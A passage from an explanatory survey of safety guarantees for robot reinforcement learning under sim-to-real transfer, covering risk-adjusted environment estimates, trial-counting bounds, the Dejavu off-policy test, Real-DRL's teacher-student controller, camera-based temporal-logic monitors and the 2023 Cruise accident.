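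The theorem guarantees that a suitable $\eta$ exists once the robot has collected some minimum number of real transitions, but it does not guarantee safety while the robot collects them at the start of deployment. The proof also requires the extra caution to strictly lower cost, whereas the paper shows only that it does not raise cost.

In practice, Han and Feng choose $\eta$ by using simulation to measure the estimation error, the sensitivity to it and the benefit of caution. The method allows pessimistic values, but for simplicity they use medians, which are too optimistic for about half the simulated environments. The limit also applies to average cost, which is a weaker requirement than an "ensuring" clause because the average can stay within the limit even if some runs end in a collision.

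Han and Feng tested the method on two tasks. In a navigation benchmark, a robot must reach a target without hitting objects or entering hazardous areas. In the other task, an automated car follows human-driven traffic, and its cost rises as it or the car behind closes a gap too quickly. They trained on 2,048 environments and tested on 64 new ones, with ten runs in each. The average test results were:

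| Training method | Navigation cost (limit 10) | Navigation reward | Driving cost (limit 20) | Driving reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single simulator | 29.6 | 91.4 | 31.0 | 284 |
| Domain randomisation | 35.9 | 83.2 | 21.6 | 405 |
| Adversarial disturbance of observations | 24.1 | 12.9 | 27.8 | 366 |
| SPiDR, which adds a pessimistic safety bound in training | 11.2 | 43.4 | 18.5 | 280 |
| Environment estimate with adjustable risk | 8.9 | 49.6 | 16.8 | 365 |

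Only the new method stayed within both limits on average. In navigation, domain randomisation had a higher cost than training in a single simulator, so varying the simulator during training does not reliably make a policy safer. The adversarially trained policy had low reward and high cost, perhaps because it was trained on disturbed observations, while the tests changed the physics.

Most of the improvement seems to come from the encoder. The navigation cost was 10.1 with the encoder but no risk adjustment, and adding the adjustment reduced it only to 8.9. The driving rewards varied too widely between tests to rank the methods by them.

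The tests were harder than the theorem requires. The car's brakes had 50% to 100% of their standard strength in training, but only 20% to 50% in testing. The method still stayed within the limit on average. However, its driving cost had a standard deviation of 3.3, so some tests may have exceeded the limit.

The "deployment" environments were also simulations, and they differed from the training environments in parameters that Han and Feng chose to vary. The experiments don't show how the encoder would respond to an effect that no simulator contained. On hardware, the encoder would also need the reward and cost of each real transition. A robot with a task monitor would have to calculate these from its sensors, so a scrape that the range finder missed would enter the estimate as a harmless step.

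### Trials on real robots

Early work with reward machines shows how heavily a gait specification can depend on a robot's sensors. In *Leveraging Human Knowledge to Learn Quadruped Locomotion Policies*, DeFazio and Zhang (2021) trained a simulated Unitree A1, a four-legged robot, to trot, pace and bound. Their reward machine for trotting has two states. It leaves one when only the front-left and back-right feet are in the air, and the other when only the front-right and back-left feet are. The robot earns a large bonus for each switch if it is moving forwards.

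In five training runs per gait, policies that used the reward machine collected reward faster than four baselines at trotting and bounding. At pacing, they learned about as fast as a baseline that received foot-contact information.

The simulator supplied the labels, and a foot counted as raised only when it was at least five centimetres off the ground. A contact switch on a real foot could not measure that height, so the robot would have to estimate it from its joint angles and posture. This particular monitor should still tolerate occasional mistakes, because its two states form a loop. If the robot misses one transition, it can trigger the same transition on its next stride.

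The 2021 paper reports only simulated runs. A later version, retitled *Learning Quadruped Locomotion Policies using Logical Rules*, adds a demonstration on a real quadruped.

*A formal methods approach to interpretable reinforcement learning for robotic planning* (Li, Serlin and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier hardware trial in which two robot arms made and served hot dogs. The team wrote the recipe in TLTL, the logic that Li, Vasile and Belta had used in 2016 for the toast-placing robot. A Jaco arm had to turn on the grill, cook a sausage for five minutes, put it in a bun and add ketchup. A Baxter robot could serve only when a hot dog was ready and a customer was present.

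A compiler turned each specification into an automaton, which supplied the reward. Conditions that would make the task fail became constraints for a safety filter based on barrier functions. The filter changed each action only as much as needed to keep the arm within its safe region and away from the grill.

Li and colleagues tracked most of the objects, including the plates, the grill and the ketchup, with an OptiTrack motion-capture system, which uses external cameras rather than the arms' own sensors. The "customer" was a green plate, and the customer predicate became true when the system located the plate inside the serving area. Most of the position labels were therefore far more dependable than those available to a robot in an ordinary kitchen. The "hot dog ready" label still depended on image recognition, using a separate camera and a trained object detector.

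They trained the policies in the V-REP simulator and ran them directly on the two robots. They present an example run in which the arms completed the task, which shows that transfer was possible but doesn't provide a success rate to compare with the one from simulation. Completing the task is also not enough to establish safety. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) warn against treating task success as direct evidence of safety in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*.

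The result contrasts with Antonova and Cruciani's experiment, in which V-REP policies failed completely at rotating a tool held by a real Baxter. The main difference is probably what the policies controlled. Rotating the tool depended on friction and on the exact timing of the arm and fingers. The hot-dog policies produced only a path for the end of each arm and left the joint movements to other software, which Li and colleagues say kept the sim-to-real gap small. The design is useful, but the trial provides little evidence about tasks in which the policy has to control forces or fast movements itself.

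Much of the newest work on task monitors has not yet been tested on hardware. Adalat and Belardinelli's quantitative monitors, Dewidar and Umili's learned symbols and Prob-IRM all date from 2025 or 2026, and their reported experiments were run in simulation. A hardware trial could test the assumptions of a perfect simulator and reliable sensors separately by running the same policy twice, once with labels from motion capture and once with labels from the robot's own sensors. Failures with motion-capture labels would suggest mainly that the simulated physics was inaccurate, and any additional failures with the robot's own labels would suggest labeling errors.

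## What simulation can and cannot show about safety

A robot can succeed as often on hardware as in simulation even though something its safety depends on has changed. Suppose a drone's safety filter is designed for braking at 5 m/s², but the real motors can brake at only 3 m/s². On a clear route the drone never has to brake hard, so it completes 97% of its flights both in the simulator and outdoors, but the filter will intervene too late the first time something blocks the route.

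Kim and colleagues' review of robotic manipulation lists sim-to-real safety evidence as a research direction. The review accepts robustness or reliability as evidence of safety only when a study links it to fewer hazards, to avoiding unsafe states or to stopping a failure from spreading. It also separates formal guarantees from statistical evidence and from empirical results such as demonstrations. Each needs a different check after transfer, since a proof needs premises that are true of the hardware and a statistic needs trials on the hardware. The drone's 97% provides neither verified premises nor hardware trials for its brakes.

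More simulated flights cannot supply the missing evidence, because they measure only the simulator.

### Counting real trials

Real trials sample the world's own transition probabilities. Gusts, worn bearings and tired batteries affect the result without anyone having to list them first. The drawback is the number of trials needed. If the true violation rate is $p$, the probability of $n$ independent trials without a violation is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

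$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Showing a rate below 1% therefore takes about 300 clean trials, and below 0.1% about 3,000. Published hardware tests are much smaller. Muratore and colleagues gave each policy 10 trials on their cart-pole and 40 on their Ball-Balancer. Even if every trial had been clean, the upper bounds would have been 26% and 7%. A single clean run, such as the example Li and colleagues present for their hot-dog robots, excludes only failure rates above 95%. One violation raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so a team that sees one needs roughly 475 trials in total to show a rate below 1%.

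The trials must also be independent, and the violations must be detected. Three hundred flights on one calm afternoon provide almost no evidence about safety in wind. If the range finder misses half of all scrapes, the bound on the rate of recorded violations is still 3/n, but the bound on the real rate is about 6/n.

Retraining the policy restarts the count of clean trials, because the earlier trials tested the old policy. A small change to the weights may alter one turn near the obstacle, and the earlier trials don't show whether the new turn is safe. Testing one retrained policy after another also raises the chance that an unsafe one passes by luck. A policy with a true violation rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a violation. If a team tests 20 such policies, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. Requiring about 600 clean trials from each would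 lower that chance to about 5%.

A change of environment restarts the count for the same reason, even if the change is not physical. In *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply the roboticists' analysis to software agents built on large pretrained models, which act by calling tools such as web services. They divide the gap into differences in observations, actions, transitions and rewards. Their main example is an observation gap, in which standard tests use mostly English requests but real users write in many languages. In a study they cite, GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% with English requests to 28.5% with Chinese ones, and Qwen3-Next-80B's rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. English trials alone, however many, could not have bounded the error rate in Chinese. The agents often chose the right tool but filled in its fields in Chinese where the software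 expected English.

### Testing a policy before it acts

Running hundreds of trials for every new version is expensive, and each trial lets an untested policy control the robot. Dejavu, a method from *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026), avoids such trials. It starts with a baseline policy that already operates safely in the production environment, the paper's term for the place where the robot works. A learning algorithm trains a replacement, the candidate, in simulation. Only the baseline acts in production, and a program uses recordings of the baseline to estimate how the candidate would behave there.

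This is possible because the baseline and the candidate face the same world. When the program divides a rollout's probability under the candidate by its probability under the baseline, the world's transition probabilities, which nobody knows, cancel and leave

$$\rho_{0:t} = \prod_{i=0}^{t}\frac{\tilde\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)},$$

where $\tilde\pi$ is the candidate and $\pi$ the baseline. The program can calculate this ratio exactly. For example, if the baseline brakes with probability 0.5 in some situation and the candidate with probability 0.6, a recorded step with braking gets a weight of 1.2 and a step without it gets 0.8. Three braking steps in a row get a weight of 1.73.

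Each step also has a cost $c_t$, which is higher when the robot does something dangerous. For each recorded run of $H$ steps, the program calculates

$$X = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma_c^{\,t}\,\min(\rho_{0:t},\rho_{\max})\,c_t .$$

The discount factor $\gamma_c$, which is 0.99 in the experiments, gives later steps less weight. If the cap $\rho_{\max}$ never takes effect, the average of $X$ over many runs approaches the candidate's expected cost in production over those $H$ steps.

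The program then has to decide whether that expected cost is below the limit $\ell$. It does this with a kind of bet. It rescales $X$ to a value $Y$ between 0 and 1 and rescales the limit to $m$, after subtracting a small allowance for costs beyond the recording. It starts with a capital of 1, and each new run multiplies the capital by

$$1+\lambda\,(m-Y).$$

The stake $\lambda$ depends only on earlier runs. Runs below the limit increase the capital, and runs above it reduce the capital. If the true average were at or above the limit, the probability of the capital ever reaching $1/\alpha_k$ would be at most $\alpha_k$. When the capital reaches that level, the candidate passes and replaces the baseline. The program can check after every batch of recordings without weakening the guarantee, whereas an ordinary confidence interval assumes a sample size fixed in advance.

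### What "probably safe" means

The guarantee covers every policy the program deploys. In the experiments, the chance that any of them has an expected cost above the limit is at most 10%. Of this, 2.5 percentage points cover the possibility that the initial policy was unsafe, and all later tests share the other 7.5.

The first test gets 1.875%, so the capital must grow about 53-fold. Later tests get shares from a series that adds up to no more than the total. When a candidate passes, its share goes to the next test, so the shares don't shrink to nothing during a run of successes. After a refusal, the next candidate can use the same recordings. This procedure addresses the problem of testing 20 policies until one passes by luck.

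"Safe" here means that the average discounted cost stays within the limit. In one benchmark, a simulated runner incurs a cost of 1 for each step above 3.21 m/s, and the limit is 5. A policy that broke the speed limit on a random 5% of its steps would be at the cost limit and still count as safe. Discounting also means that late violations add little to the total. A cost of 1 on step 500 adds less than 0.01.

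Both features conflict with an "ensuring" clause, because a single violation at any step breaks it. For short tasks, a designer could assign a cost of 1 to the first violation and 0 to any later ones. On a 40-step task like SPECTRL's, discounting would multiply that cost by at least about 0.68, so an expected cost below 0.01 would mean that fewer than 1.5% of runs violate the clause.

### Why a bad simulator only costs data

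The simulator produces the candidate, but the test uses no values calculated in the simulator. A poor simulator tends to produce candidates that fail the test or need many recordings to pass. A candidate whose true cost is above the limit can pass only by chance, and the test's error probability already accounts for this.

Tangri and Calliess prove a lower bound on the data needed. Let $s$, the slack, be the distance between the candidate's true cost and the limit, and let $w$ be the largest possible value of $X$. Leaving out the allowance for costs after the recording ends, the expected number of runs before a candidate passes is at least

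$$2\ln\!\left(\frac{1}{\alpha_k}\right)\frac{w-\ell}{s}.$$

At the first test on the running benchmark, $w$ is about 272 and the bound is roughly 2,120 divided by $s$. A candidate with a true cost of 1 therefore needs at least 530 runs on average, and one with a true cost of 3 needs at least 1,060, slightly more than the 1,024 that a single test may collect. If an optimistic simulator leads the learning algorithm to a policy that barely meets the limit in production, the test may never collect enough data to pass that policy.

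The approach also works best for candidates that resemble the baseline. If the candidate often takes actions that the baseline rarely takes, a few recordings get very large weights and the estimate becomes unreliable. If it takes an action that the baseline never takes, the recordings contain no evidence about that action. The training method therefore penalises departures from the baseline, which makes Dejavu better suited to gradual improvement than to finding a new route round the building.

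### Dejavu's benchmarks

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three tasks, with 20 training runs on each. The "production" environment was another simulation with different physics, and the training simulator was deliberately too optimistic:

| | Half-cheetah runner | Navigation to a goal | Icy lake grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour that costs 1 per step | Running faster than 3.21 m/s | Being inside a hazard area or next to a wall | Standing on ice |
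| Cost limit | 5 | 8 | 1.4 |
| Difference in production | Motors 10–30% stronger, less damping | Motors 10–30% stronger, less damping, actions one step late | Moves succeed 30–40% of the time, not 50% |
| Average production steps used | 9.57 million | 8.65 million | 0.80 million |
| Average weight kept after capping | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Dejavu's safety guarantee held on all three tasks, and it earned more reward than the two other methods that stayed safe. One was SPiDR, a pessimistic training method that uses no production data. However, Tangri and Calliess chose SPiDR's level of pessimism by trying several values in the production environments, and they did not count those trials. The other safe method is older and, like Dejavu, tests candidates on recorded data, but its policies barely improved. Constrained policy optimisation, which trains directly in production, earned the most reward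 but often deployed policies that exceeded the cost limit.

Twenty runs are too few to confirm the 10% figure by experiment. Even with no failures in 20, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 14%, so the guarantee depends mainly on the proof. The amount of data is also large for a physical machine, since 9.57 million steps take about 53 hours at 50 commands a second, though the baseline can do useful work in that time.

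### Dejavu's assumptions

The proof requires that the cap $\rho_{\max}$ never takes effect, but it did in the experiments, so the theorem, as stated, does not cover any of the three. The average weight on the running task was 0.80, and without capping it would be 1. Capping lowers the estimated cost and so makes an unsafe candidate more likely to pass. By Tangri and Calliess's formula, losing 20% of the weight at every step could lower the estimated cost by up to 20, when the limit is 5. The true bias is probably much smaller, because the formula assumes the maximum cost wherever weight was lost.

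The allowance for costs after the recording ends is negligible for runs of 1,000 steps. On the icy lake, however, runs last 100 steps, and the published formula gives an allowance of about 37 against a limit of 1.4, so no candidate could pass. The experiment presumably counted no cost after an episode ended. That is reasonable for a game that stops, but the theorem covers endless runs.

The guarantee also requires that no one train or choose the candidate using production data recorded from the current baseline. If a team adjusts its simulator to match those recordings, trains a candidate in it and then tests the candidate on the same recordings, the guarantee no longer applies. The team would need to reserve separate data for improving the simulator.

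Tangri and Calliess also assume independent runs in a world whose dynamics don't change, and acknowledge that many working systems don't fit this. A drone with an ageing battery would break the assumption, because recordings made in spring would no longer match how it flies in autumn.

Dejavu treats the recorded costs as correct. Suppose a robot is assigned a cost of 1 for each step in contact with an obstacle, and its contact sensor misses 30% of such steps. A candidate with an average recorded cost of 4.9 would meet a limit of 5, but its true average cost would be 7. More recordings would only strengthen the program's conclusion that the candidate meets the limit, because the calculation is correct for the recorded cost. If the designer knows that the sensor never misses more than 30% of contacts in any state, testing against a limit of 3.5 would correct the error. No such adjustment works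 for a blind spot where the sensor misses every contact. The method therefore needs a reliable sensor, or at least one with a known error rate, even though it does not need a perfect simulator.

### Learning on the physical robot

A robot can also learn on the hardware. *Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) describes a system with a "student", a neural-network policy that learns by reinforcement, and a "teacher", a controller calculated from a physics model. A trigger selects which of them acts.

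The designer sets limits on the robot's state, such as its body height and speed, and a smaller region inside those limits. The student acts while the state stays in the smaller region. When the state reaches the edge of it, control passes to the teacher, which works as follows:

1. It updates a linear model of the robot from the latest sensor reading.
2. It solves a set of matrix inequalities to find a feedback rule that keeps the robot within its limits.
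3. It applies the rule until the robot is back in the smaller region, and the student takes over again.

The gap between the two boundaries allows for delays in computing and in the motors. The student learns from its own actions and from the teacher's. The teacher's share of the training examples grows as the robot gets closer to its limits, so the student sees more of the rare situations in which a mistake is dangerous.

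Each time a policy changes, the count of safe trials has to start again. Real-DRL avoids this problem because its safety argument depends on the teacher, which doesn't learn. Mao and colleagues prove that the teacher keeps the robot within its limits if the difference between the teacher's model and the robot's real motion stays below a known bound. They acknowledge that the difference may exceed this bound in conditions such as a snow squall, so they add a mechanism that estimates it from measured motion, much as a model monitor does, and corrects the teacher's actions.

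In the main hardware test, a four-legged robot walked indoors in 15-second episodes. The comparison policy, which had trained in a simulator with randomised friction and delays, failed to keep the real robot within its limits, both when the researchers deployed it directly and when it continued to learn on the robot. Real-DRL kept the robot safe. The researchers also showed the robot coping under Real-DRL with kicks, a sideways push, a sudden load of about 4 lb on its back and a real communication fault.

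The comparison overstates the sim-to-real gap because the target speed also changed, from 0.6 m/s in simulator training to 0.35 m/s on the real robot. Mao and colleagues chose this difference to show their method's strengths. Some of the comparison policy's failure may therefore come from the new target rather than the new physics.

To see what the student had learned, researchers switched off the teacher in episode 20, after less than 300 seconds of practice, and the robot stayed safe. The student learned quickly, but one safe episode is very weak evidence about its failure rate, so the teacher is still needed.

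On a simulated outdoor course with rough ground and ice, only two of six controllers finished, the full system and the teacher alone. The full system took 45 seconds and the teacher 56, so the student improved performance but was not necessary for safety. Mao and colleagues report a single figure for each controller, with no measure of variation.

Real-DRL removes the need for an accurate training simulator, but the trigger, the teacher and the mismatch estimate all use the same sensor readings. If the robot overestimates its body height by five centimetres, it can sink below the safe height before the trigger responds. The method also handles only limits that stay the same throughout a run, so a task monitor would still have to track whether the robot has visited q.

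### Monitoring through a camera

Many robots cannot directly measure the predicates in their specifications. A camera doesn't output "holding the cup", so engineers usually train a classifier for each such predicate. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) replaces these classifiers with comparisons between images.

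A pretrained neural network, the encoder, turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Images of similar scenes usually get similar embeddings. The designer supplies one or more reference images of the condition, and the predicate is true when

$$\min_{g} \lVert z_t - z_g\rVert \le \epsilon,$$

where $z_t$ is the embedding of the current image, $z_g$ that of a reference image and $\epsilon$ a threshold. The designer combines these predicates with "eventually", "always" and "until", as in other temporal logics. In one example, the specification is "always not grasped" and the threshold is 0.409. Over four frames the distances are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The last is above the threshold, so the monitor reports a violation at the frame where the gripper takes hold of the object.

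The threshold decides what counts as similar enough. Kapoor and colleagues set it in two ways, both using recorded runs with a correct label for every frame. One picks the threshold with the highest F1 score. The other, conformal calibration, limits the risk of missing a true case:

1. For each calibration run, take the frames where the predicate is really true and find the largest distance among them. This is the hardest true frame to recognise in that run.
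2. Sort these distances from smallest to largest.
3. With $n$ runs and an accepted error level $\alpha$, use the distance in position $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$ as the threshold.

With 40 runs and an error level of 10%, the threshold is the 37th smallest distance. In at least 90% of new runs, the monitor will then recognise every frame in which the predicate is true. This guarantee holds even if the encoder is poor, but the threshold will then be loose and the monitor will make many false detections.

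Kapoor and colleagues first tested this on a simulated car with known positions. In the results below, precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of true frames that the monitor detects:

| Predicate | Best-F1 threshold: precision | Best-F1 threshold: recall | Conformal threshold: precision | Conformal threshold: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
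| Near the obstacle | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.92 |

Conformal calibration raised recall for the goal but slightly lowered it for the obstacle, where a missed detection is more dangerous. For the goal, higher recall came with more false detections, and falsely detecting arrival can permanently move a task monitor to the next stage. A designer who uses the goal predicate to advance a monitor might do better to calibrate against false detections instead.

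The best-F1 version had an average F1 score of 0.82 across three simulated manipulation tasks, and the conformal version scored 0.79. Two other embedding-based methods scored 0.79 and 0.75. Both versions did much worse on a block-sorting task, scoring 0.59 and 0.56.

Kapoor and colleagues also tested the monitor on recordings of real robot arms from DROID, a large public dataset. Over five recordings, its average F1 score was 0.81, and it got the order of the stages right in four. A small vision-language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, scored 0.39. The correct labels came from the gripper's position reading, so a gripper that closed on nothing would count as holding an object. The monitor did not control a robot in this test.

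The conformal guarantee requires the calibration runs and the new runs to be exchangeable, meaning they come from the same distribution and their order carries no information. Suppose the threshold from daytime recordings is 0.40 and evening light adds 0.05 to every distance. The monitor then misses every true frame whose daytime distance would have been above 0.35, and the operators get no warning that the 90% figure no longer applies. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that shifts of this general kind explain the weak results on block sorting.

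A guarantee calibrated in a simulator may not hold on hardware because simulated images differ from real ones, even though the simulator can label every frame correctly. Domain randomisation could loosen the threshold, but it would not make the simulated and real runs exchangeable. A new policy can also break the exchangeability assumption by approaching objects from angles absent from the calibration runs, so the team would need new labelled recordings for the same reason it would need new safety trials.

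### An accident after a wrong reading

A collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows how a sensible rule can cause harm when its input is wrong. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. An engineering review that Cruise commissioned from the firm Exponent found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. Cruise recalled the software the following month so that its cars would stay stopped after similar collisions.

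The taxi was not an agent trained with a task monitor, so the accident doesn't show how often such agents fail. But it resembles what happens when a monitor receives a wrong label. Pulling out of traffic is a reasonable response to a minor side impact, and the car did this as designed. A simulator that supplied the true type of each collision could have tested the rule thousands of times without revealing the problem, because the fault was in the classification. A monitor that used the same classification would have recorded a correct response while the car was dragging the pedestrian.
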